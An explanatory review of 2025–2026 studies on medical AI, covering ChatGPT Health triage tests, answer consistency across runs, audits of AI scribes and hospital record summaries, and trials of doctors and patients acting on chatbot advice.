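OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that lets users connect their medical records and ask about their health, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its advice on how urgently patients should seek care. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), they wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each of the 60 versions.

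Each vignette had 16 variants, made by combining four factors. The patient was white or Black, and a man or a woman. Half the variants included a remark that wrongly played down or exaggerated the problem, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious. Half included an obstacle to care, such as limited insurance. The prompt required the model to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now), even if it would normally ask questions first.

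In a result that made headlines, ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. The figure comes from 64 answers about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). In all 33 undertriaged answers, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

| Emergency | Undertriaged, with findings | Undertriaged, symptoms and history only |
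|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The researchers analysed the four textbook emergencies in the bottom row separately, and including them would lower the rate from 52% to 17%. One of the journal's reviewers, whose comments appear with *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, made a similar point and added that 960 answers were not 960 real tests if most of the variations made no difference. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT Health handled this asthma attack badly, but it does not show how often the product misses emergencies in general.

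Of the four changes, only the misleading remark had a statistically significant effect. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two levels of urgency, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers when the prompt included such a remark and 3.3% when it did not. The results for race, sex and obstacles to care were too imprecise to rule out an important effect.

Each variant ran only once, so it is hard to tell the effect of a changed detail from random variation in the model's answers. In the ketoacidosis case with findings, for example, ChatGPT Health undertriaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. If race made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 28% of the time. Repeating each variant ten times would have helped to distinguish an effect of race from chance.

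Adding test results to the vignette changed how often the product showed its suicide helpline banner, by more than chance can explain. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the vignette contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal test results, even though normal blood tests do not make such a patient safer. For another patient, adding findings raised the count from seven of 16 to all 16.

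Ramaswamy and colleagues also argue that the banner appeared less reliably for patients at higher risk, who had a specific method in mind. The counts in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* give this little support, since the banner appeared in 17% of replies to those patients and 20% of replies to the others. The evidence that the banner was unpredictable is much stronger.

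### Replies from OpenAI and other researchers

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The company had designed it for conversations with follow-up questions and was still improving it while access was limited. OpenAI also said in a news release that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that people will bring emergencies to it whatever its intended purpose. OpenAI has since announced Health in ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, so the January results may not describe the current product.

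Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed challenge in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the basic version of all 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied whether the question used the original wording or a patient's own style, and whether the model had to pick a letter or could reply freely. Two LLM judges converted the free replies into letters. The rates below cover the same four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes as the 52% figure.

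| Wording of the question | Model picks a letter | Model replies freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% undertriaged | 35% undertriaged |
| Patient's own style | 21% undertriaged | 50% undertriaged |

Every miss behind the 50% figure was advice to get care the same day, which the judges had to fit into the "24 to 48 hours" category, so the figure replicates the original result less closely than it appears to. Many replies were also conditional, typically advising the patient to check his blood sugar and go to the emergency department if it was above a certain level. OpenAI's objection has some merit, because a test that ends after one message scores the first reply as if it were the final advice.

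The format also changed results in the other direction. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free replies but in none of 25 when it had to choose a letter. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 25 free replies but in only four of 25 when choosing a letter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats. The critique treats this as a flaw in the measurement, but it is also an inconsistency in the models, because a patient who asks for a one-letter answer could get different advice from one who asks for an explanation.

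Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results do not rule out a problem with it. ChatGPT Health's five misses on ketoacidosis are the hardest to excuse, since all six models they tested recommended the emergency department for that patient in every run and format, although the models were given only the basic version of the case. The asthma case is more debatable. Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send this patient to the emergency room, but the physician who audited the replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think this was the only defensible advice.

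### When doctors differ too

Landon and colleagues chose decisions that divide doctors, so a split between models does not mean that half of them were wrong. In a commentary for Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, they wrote that six clinicians would probably disagree as well. They were more surprised that the same model gave different answers to the same question.

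*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* points out that doctors can usually explain why they disagree with a colleague. One may worry more about bleeding and another about stroke. A model that recommends a transfusion in three runs and advises against it in two also gives reasons each time, but they don't explain the change, because the patient is the same. None of the six models in the Pennsylvania study described the decision as close. OpenEvidence gave the firmest advice, which a busy doctor could easily have taken for certainty. Still, none of these experiments gave the same doctors the same case twice, so they cannot show that models contradict themselves more often than doctors do.

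Variation is clearly a fault when some answers fall outside the range that informed doctors would accept. This happened with the antibiotic recommendations, where the specialists marked 45% of OpenEvidence's choices and 64% of ChatGPT's as incorrect. In the triage test, 30 of the 32 shifts that followed a misleading remark stayed within the levels that the physicians had accepted. Even these shifts are a weakness, because a friend's mistaken opinion should not decide how soon a patient sees a doctor.

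When all the answers are acceptable, the main problem is that the user sees only one of them. A doctor who knew that a model's answers were split three to two on whether to restart a blood thinner could discuss both options with the patient. Landon and colleagues therefore suggest asking the question again or consulting more than one model.

### Consistent and wrong

Repeating a question exposes an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. Suppose a model recommends drugs A, B and C in 70%, 20% and 10% of runs, and B is the right drug. At a temperature of zero, it will recommend A every time, apart from rare computing differences. Agreement between two runs rises from 54% to 100%, while accuracy falls from 20% to zero.

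In the Pennsylvania study, Gemini 2.0 Flash advised in all five runs that the man with pneumonia stay in hospital, and it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. His creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, had risen by 0.25 mg/dL in a day, but the usual definition requires a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL within two days. Another day in hospital may have been reasonable, but asking five times would only have made the mistaken reason look more reliable.

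Hariprasad found the same pattern across hundreds of questions. Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on all three question sets but the least accurate of the four models trained to follow instructions, answering 33.0% to 43.5% of questions correctly. Llama 3.2 changed its answers more often but got 49.0% to 65.0% right. A model can also be consistent for reasons unrelated to medicine. If it always chose option A out of five, it would score 100% for consistency and about 20% for accuracy. D'Amario and colleagues saw a milder form of this in ClinicalGPT, which strongly favoured one option, often A, and performed close to chance.

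Agreement across runs can still indicate that an answer is right if the model is accurate enough. At a temperature of 0.3, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B gave the same answer in all ten runs on 25 questions, and 14 of those answers (56%) were right, compared with 35% of its answers overall. At a temperature of 1, where chance has more influence, it gave consistent answers to only 14 questions, but ten of them were right. Diabetica-7B, a diabetes model, gave consistent answers to 29 questions at the lower temperature, of which 16 were wrong, and to ten at the higher temperature, of which seven were wrong. Pinhanez and colleagues likewise found that, at low temperatures, models that were more accurate overall were also more accurate when their answers were consistent.

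## Audits of AI scribes and record summaries

To check accuracy, auditors compare an AI scribe's note with a transcript of the consultation, or a summary with the patient's record. Repeating a question to a model only measures how consistent its answers are. Unlike patients' complaints, an audit can find errors that nobody has noticed. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *Lancet Digital Health* review of 52 scribe studies published between 2023 and 2026. Few of the studies formally checked accuracy, and omissions were a recurring problem in those that did.

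### Notes checked sentence by sentence

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes, nearly all drafted by a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The notes were based on transcripts, mostly of mock British GP consultations with actors as patients. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, then searched the transcript for clinically relevant content missing from the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

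| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Where major errors were most common | The plan | Details of the current problem |

A major error is one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Asgari and colleagues graded the risk from each major error by combining its likelihood with the harm it could cause, using scales adapted from medical device safety.

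Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 29% negated something clinically relevant. For example, a note might record that the GP's 79-year-old patient said she never felt dizzy. Asgari and colleagues found these negations the most worrying, because a later reader without the transcript cannot tell which version is true. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which they point out often contains direct instructions to colleagues or patients.

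There were nine omissions for every hallucination. Omissions look only about twice as common in the two rates because the rates have different denominators. The omission rate is calculated over all the sentences in a consultation, including many that no note should include, such as greetings and small talk. A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

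The 1.47% figure is an average over 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, and their results varied widely. One workflow produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, while some changes to the prompts cut errors sharply. The 450 notes seem to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a scribe company, and the first experiments used prompts from its product. The study carefully records one company's development work, but it does not give the error rate of a scribe in clinical use.

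### From sentences to whole notes

Doctors sign whole notes, where small error rates per sentence add up as they do in long benchmark answers. At 1.47% per sentence, and if errors are independent, the chance that a 25-sentence note contains at least one hallucination is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁵ ≈ 31%

The notes in this study averaged 29 sentences, which raises the figure to about 35%. But errors probably cluster, since one misheard word can put the same mistake into the history, the assessment and the plan. If every affected note had two hallucinations, the 191 hallucinations would have been in about 96 of the 450 notes, or 21%.

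*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits to a San Francisco hospital. Of these summaries, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% left out something clinically relevant, and 33% had no errors. Hallucinations were again most common in the plan. Most of the errors were unlikely to do much harm, with an average harm score of 0.57 on a seven-point scale.

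Much of the gap between 42% and 1.47% could come from counting summaries instead of sentences. Published comparisons often mix the two. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and the lower figure matches Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence.

### Three commercial scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes, identified only as Scribes A, B and C, on the same 142 consultations. None of the consultations involved a real patient. Fifty-seven were recordings of mock British GP consultations from the collection that Asgari and colleagues used, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. In 30 of those 40, they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle.

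Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes for each consultation, using a different template for each note. Scribes B and C received audio. None had access to a patient record. Together they produced 565 notes, most between 9 and 11 August 2026 and the rest in June.

Language models did nearly all of the checking. Claude Opus 5 checked every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for any other error, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. Removing those it rated unimportant left 5,898. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately compared each of these with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could reasonably defend what the scribe had written. GPT-5.4 settled disagreements, after which 618 of the 5,898 (10.5%) remained.

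At least one of these verified failures appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). This is close to the 31% calculated from Asgari and colleagues' data only by coincidence, and does not mean the two studies agree. That calculation illustrates how a rate per sentence converts to a rate per note, and it covers only hallucinations. This audit also counted omissions and other errors, in different products and under a different standard of review.

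Verified failures appeared in 21.3% of Scribe A's notes, 40.4% of Scribe B's and 42.3% of Scribe C's. Fox and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, partly because the products received the consultations in different forms. Scribe A had the lowest rate and wrote half the notes, so giving each product equal weight would raise the overall rate to about 35%. The source of the consultation mattered as much as the product. The rate was 43.4% for notes on the mock British consultations, 28.3% for the American visits and 13.5% to 18.3% for the consultations the researchers wrote. The planted details therefore do not explain the high overall rate, but a different mix of consultations would have changed it.

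### What the scribes got wrong

The 618 findings include many duplicates, because several searches could find the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The table gives the five largest groups and one much smaller one.

| Failure | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medicines | 111 | 47 | 33 |
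| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 |
| Diagnosis stated aloud but missing from the note | 53 | 32 | 22 |
| "Yesterday" and similar phrases turned into calendar dates | 44 | 20 | 17 |
| Physical examination recorded for a remote consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 |
| Withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 |

Some of the medication errors were confusions of names. Cetraben, a skin cream, was recorded as cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Another note said that a patient who took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps was taking nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, and Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. This error is more dangerous than the invented penicillin allergy because aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, and the false entry could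 lead a doctor to withhold it.

In ten telephone consultations, Scribes B and C recorded findings from physical examinations that could not have taken place. In one of them, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. Scribe C's note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The patient had presumably described the rash, but a later reader would think that a clinician had seen it. Fox and colleagues do not know how many of the other consultations were remote, so they cannot say how often scribes make this mistake.

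A clinician proposed a thumb splint (spica) and immediately changed their mind: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B made the same kind of error. Scribe A recorded an abandoned idea as the final decision, which fits none of the usual error categories because the scribe neither invented the splint nor misheard it. The example comes from a single consultation, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

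A related and more common error was recording plans as completed. One note listed a heart tracing as done when the clinic still had to book it, and another turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions. A colleague who read that the tracing had been done might never order it.

Invented identities and invented dates, two of the large groups of failures, may be less common in practice, because a scribe connected to the patient's record would have the patient's name and sex and a source for the date. Excluding both groups lowers the share of notes with a verified failure from 31.3% to 24.8%. The scribe could still invent specific details to fill gaps elsewhere in the note.

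Fox and colleagues rated 77% of the verified findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. The earlier stages had removed most of the trivial errors, so that percentage does not apply to scribes' errors in general.

### How the review instruction changed the count

Fox and colleagues found that the strict instruction had a very large effect on these results. They had Claude Opus 5 review all 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, keeping the model, evidence and settings the same and changing only the instruction.

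Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject a candidate if it was unsure or if the note was at all defensible, for instance as a paraphrase, a reasonable clinical inference or a clinically unimportant detail. Under the lenient instruction, it had to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

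| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with a verified failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of candidates verified from 9.3% to 79.0%, with 902 candidates moving from rejected to verified and none moving the other way. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 as reviewer found failures in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did.

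The strict panel verified 4.3% of candidates involving text under the wrong heading, and the lenient review verified 88.5%, one of the largest differences in the experiment. For example, the draft note for the 79-year-old woman might mention her dizziness under the heading for past illnesses. A strict reviewer can defend this because the information is in the note. A lenient reviewer would want it moved, because a colleague who reads only the current symptoms will miss it.

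Neither standard gives the true error rate. Almost every note contained something a careful reader might want to change, but fewer than a third contained an error that still counted after a determined attempt to excuse it. A hospital choosing a scribe needs to know which of these a supplier has counted. According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England expects organisations that adopt scribes to obtain the supplier's error rate but does not set a standard for measuring it. Two suppliers could therefore report very different rates for equally good products.

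Clinicians checked a small sample of the results without knowing which candidates the models had verified. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 verified failures, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be errors. The models had rated those 13 as highly important before rejecting them, so they were not typical rejections. Still, the result suggests that 31.3% is more likely to underestimate than overestimate the share of notes a clinician would want to correct.

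Another possible explanation is that clinicians tend to accept an error once someone has pointed it out. The two clinicians judged 45 of 46 items genuine. Fox and colleagues cite a study of another company's scribe in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while clinicians working without its help found them in only 6.2%. The question clinicians are asked may affect the error count as much as the instruction given to a model.

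Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so the company could benefit from the conclusion that scribes need closer evaluation. They released their prompts, all 618 findings and the supporting passages from the transcripts, so others can repeat the method. Others cannot recheck the original notes, because the products' terms restrict publication.

### How many of the errors are omissions

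Earlier audits, as summarised by Fox and colleagues, found that most of the scribes' errors were omissions. Biro and colleagues found a share of 54% for one product and 83% for another, and Anderson and colleagues found 76% across five products. The share calculated from Asgari and colleagues' counts is 90%. In the audit of Scribes A, B and C, omissions made up only 23% of the verified failures.

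The count of verified omissions does not show that newer scribes leave out less. The strict panel verified 24.6% of candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of candidate omissions. Checking whether a drug name appears in the transcript is easy, but deciding whether a missing symptom belonged in the note takes judgement, so an instruction to reject doubtful cases removes most omissions. If the panel had verified omissions at the same rate as fabrications, they would have been the largest group of errors. LLM judges are also poor at noticing what a note lacks, so the searches may have missed some omissions.

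Fox and colleagues examined 40 rejected omissions, ten of which the panel had rejected because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. That rule is sensible when the reader has time for the whole note, but a reader who checks only the medication list could miss the fact.

Counting notes with errors, rather than individual errors, brings the results closer together. The strict panel found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor and colleagues had physicians check 356 notes that an AI scribe had drafted from their own clinics in July and August 2024. The physicians reported accidental omissions in 18% of these notes, according to Fox and colleagues. The study has the advantage of using real patients, but the physicians worked from memory and could not report what they had forgotten. They also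 checked fewer than 5% of the 7,545 notes written during the pilot.

### A summary tool that used 5.8% of the notes

A scribe works from one conversation, whereas a tool that summarises a hospital record may have hundreds of documents to choose from. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated one such tool, Epic IP Insights, at a group of seven hospitals in a preprint dated 31 August 2026. The tool is part of Epic's electronic record system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results.

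The researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters. They built an automatic detector that split each summary into single factual statements and checked each one for hallucinations. In the 671 summaries not used to develop or test the detector, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements, or about seven of the 60 in an average summary. Nearly every summary would contain at least one flagged statement, unless the flagged statements were heavily concentrated in a few summaries.

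The reliability of the 11.79% figure depends on the detector, which disagreed with physicians on nine of 295 statements in a test (96.95% agreement). If it performed equally well elsewhere, the true rate could be as low as about 9%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, or as high as about 15%, if every one was a missed error. But the 295 statements came from only five summaries, too few to show how well the detector works across a hospital's range of patients.

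On average, the tool used 5.8% of the patient's available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another a great deal. An older study that Fox and colleagues cite found 54% to 78% duplication between successive notes, and a recent discharge summary can contain most of what a doctor needs from the 20 notes before it. Yesil Science therefore goes too far in calling the tool's selection cherry-picking. But the tool could easily miss a fact that appears only once, such as a drug reaction that a nurse recorded two years ago. The 5.8% figure doesn't show how often this happens. To measure that, someone would have to read the full records and list what each summary should have included.

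Technical limits may partly explain such selective reading. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego Health, which used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The notes and summary together could not exceed 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, and the tool drew on only three types of note. Current models can take in far more text, so a tool that still reads a small fraction of the record probably does so because of its design.

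When the tool produced a summary again, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Some of the differences may be harmless, since two good summaries can select different details.

### Comparisons with notes written by people

Doctors also make mistakes in their notes, so an error rate for AI scribes alone does not show whether scribes make records better or worse. Fox and colleagues did not audit any notes written by clinicians, so their figure of 31.3% has no clinician baseline.

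Asgari and colleagues compared GPT-4's notes with notes that clinicians wrote from the same kind of transcript. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. Working from a transcript is easier than remembering a consultation at the end of a clinic, so everyday notes may well leave out more. Asgari and colleagues also say that their best set-ups made fewer errors than people do, but they base this on an earlier study, which found an average of one error and four omissions in each human note. The two studies had different reviewers who applied different standards, and Fox and colleagues' experiment shows how much that can matter.

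The most direct comparison that Fox and colleagues cite is by Palm and colleagues, all of whom had ties to the company whose scribe they tested. Reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. One possible reason for the surprisingly high figure for physicians is that doctors know things that nobody says aloud. A GP who remembers from the record that a patient is allergic to penicillin may write it down, and a reviewer who has only the recording would count this true statement as unsupported. If so, checking notes against the transcript overstates doctors' error rate.

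Most other comparisons use quality ratings. Fox and colleagues describe research by Reddy and colleagues in which 30 raters compared notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five standard cases, without knowing which were which. The human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) found a similar gap in notes used to hand over patients from the emergency department to another team. Physicians' notes got full marks for correctness in 91% of ratings, compared with 65% for the model's. Newer models may have closed some of the gap since then.

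Average scores can hide differences in how many summaries reviewers trust. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, reviewers at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries and found no significant difference in correctness or total score. Yet at least one reviewer did not trust 43 of the model's summaries (14.7%), compared with 13 of the physicians' (4.5%).

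Ratings can also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two people rated each of 220 emergency notes. The correlation between their scores was 0.07, which is close to no agreement. Later versions of the scale they used are common in scribe research.

Physicians' own reports are another weak substitute for an audit. According to epocrates (2026), a Stanford team concluded from a pilot of AI-written hospital summaries that such tools may carry minimal safety risk, but the safety results came from physicians' reports. The same physicians were poor judges of the time they saved. TechTarget reports that more than 65% of them thought the tool made them faster, but the measured average saving was 2.9 minutes per summary, which was not statistically significant.

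Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, tested a summary-drafting tool built into Epic's record system on 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts than in the summaries that residents (doctors in training) had written themselves, but the residents had edited a smaller share of the AI text, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. Automation bias would produce this pattern, although the AI drafts may also have needed less rewriting for style.

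## Trials with doctors and patients using the tools

Clinician review may not be enough to guard against model errors, though hospitals and developers often cite it as the safeguard. The residents' light editing at NYU Langone is one reason for doubt. Other researchers have tested the safeguard directly by giving people a model's advice and scoring their decisions. In these trials, people made many errors, both by accepting bad advice and by ignoring good advice.

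### Doctors working with GPT-5.4

In April 2026 Wu and colleagues gave cases from NOHARM to 101 US physicians, nearly all in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six patients: two using web searches and ordinary references without AI, two with a chat window connected to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial AI products. This produced 606 plans, 202 under each condition. The team scored them the same way as the models' answers.

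In this crossover trial, every physician worked under all three conditions, so each doctor can be compared with herself. Suppose one doctor scores 60 without AI and 65 with it, while another scores 40 and 45. If each doctor worked under only one condition, the 20-point gap between them could easily hide the 5-point effect of the AI. The weakness of this design is carryover. A doctor who has just watched GPT-5.4 list follow-up appointments may add them to her next plan, which she writes without it, and this would make the benefit look smaller than it is. Wu and colleagues varied the order of the conditions and adjusted for that order, which reduces the problem but cannot remove it.

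Plans scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with ordinary references. One reason is that many physicians didn't use the AI. The chat transcripts cover 222 cases from 72 physicians, so the other 29 apparently never consulted the GPT-5.4 assistant, although every physician had it for at least two cases. Those who used it averaged 1.8 messages per case.

The main analysis compares plans by the condition the trial assigned, whether or not the physician used the AI. If the AI added ten points to a plan and physicians used it in 60% of cases, this analysis would show an average gain of six points, roughly what a hospital could expect from making the tool available. Wu and colleagues also compared plans by actual use and found a larger gap. They treat this comparison as exploratory because the physicians chose when to use the AI, and careful physicians may both consult it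 more and write better plans anyway.

Even with AI, the physicians scored below leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added everything it suggested, their plans would have outscored both what they wrote and GPT-5.4's suggestions alone, evidently because the physicians knew things that the model missed.

The scoring probably favours the models somewhat. Doctors received no marks for a good idea if none of the eight models used to build the marking scheme had suggested it. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that doctors may not see counselling and follow-up as part of their answer, even though the instructions asked for a comprehensive plan. The comparison between doctors with and without AI is more reliable because the same rules applied to both.

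### Doctors given wrong advice

The physicians saw GPT-5.4's real answers, so the trial does not isolate the effect of wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which researchers deliberately added errors to the advice. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained errors.

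| Result | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw correct advice. If the errors affected only the other three, they lowered the reasoning score in those cases by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. The errors misled doctors even though they had taken the course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

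The comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so the trial does not show that a tool with some errors is worse than no tool. Suppose that, compared with no advice, correct advice adds 5 points to a doctor's score and wrong advice takes away 23, preserving the trial's 28-point gap. The tool would then raise the average score if it was wrong in fewer than about 18% of cases, whereas in the trial it was wrong in half. The 5-point figure is invented, but whether a tool helps on average depends heavily on how often it is wrong. An average can also hide a few disastrous errors.

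In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. As a warning, half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial cannot show which cue helped because they saw both together. The traffic light also depends on other models detecting the mistake, and if they all made the same one, it would falsely reassure the doctor.

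### Errors in drafted messages

Doctors have to work out an answer when they diagnose a vignette, but they only have to approve a drafted reply to a patient. In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from a hospital system in the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 simulated messages with AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission.

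*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors, depending on the error, failed to deal adequately with errors in AI-drafted patient messages. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, so several others must have edited a draft and still left the error in. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

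At these rates, checking would only reduce a 2% error rate to between 1.3% and 1.5%. These figures are rough because they come from 20 doctors and four errors. The doctors also did not know the patients. A GP who remembers that a patient has kidney disease might notice a dangerous painkiller in a draft that a stranger would approve.

Drafts can also influence what doctors think to write. Medical Xpress (2024) describes an older study in which replies that doctors had edited were closer in length and content to the AI's drafts than to replies the doctors wrote themselves. Doctors kept educational material they seemed to find useful, but a doctor who starts from a draft may also leave out what the draft left out. Bitterman, one of the researchers, called human review essential but said "it isn't a single solution".

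Checking drafts also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. As its title indicates, mistakes in AI drafts can use up the time doctors hoped to save. Doctors with full inboxes then have a reason to check less carefully.

### Members of the public using chatbots

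Patients have less medical knowledge than doctors with which to check an answer, and they also have to decide what to tell the model. In a trial led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave them written scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, February 2026). Participants had to name the conditions they had considered and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally used at home, most often an internet search.

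When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

| Stage | Share that named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model with the whole scenario | 91% to 99% |
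| Model in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 35% |

Part of the loss came from participants giving the models incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began this way, and that participants added symptoms later in only seven of those. The rest of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. The share was only slightly higher, at 38.7%, among the conditions participants chose. One participant trusted the answer because the AI "seemed pretty confident".

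The models also made errors. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The first person could not have known that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite answer.

The control group did about as well as chatbot users at choosing what to do, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so. The chatbots therefore gave these participants no measurable advantage over their usual methods, even though the models alone did better than either group.

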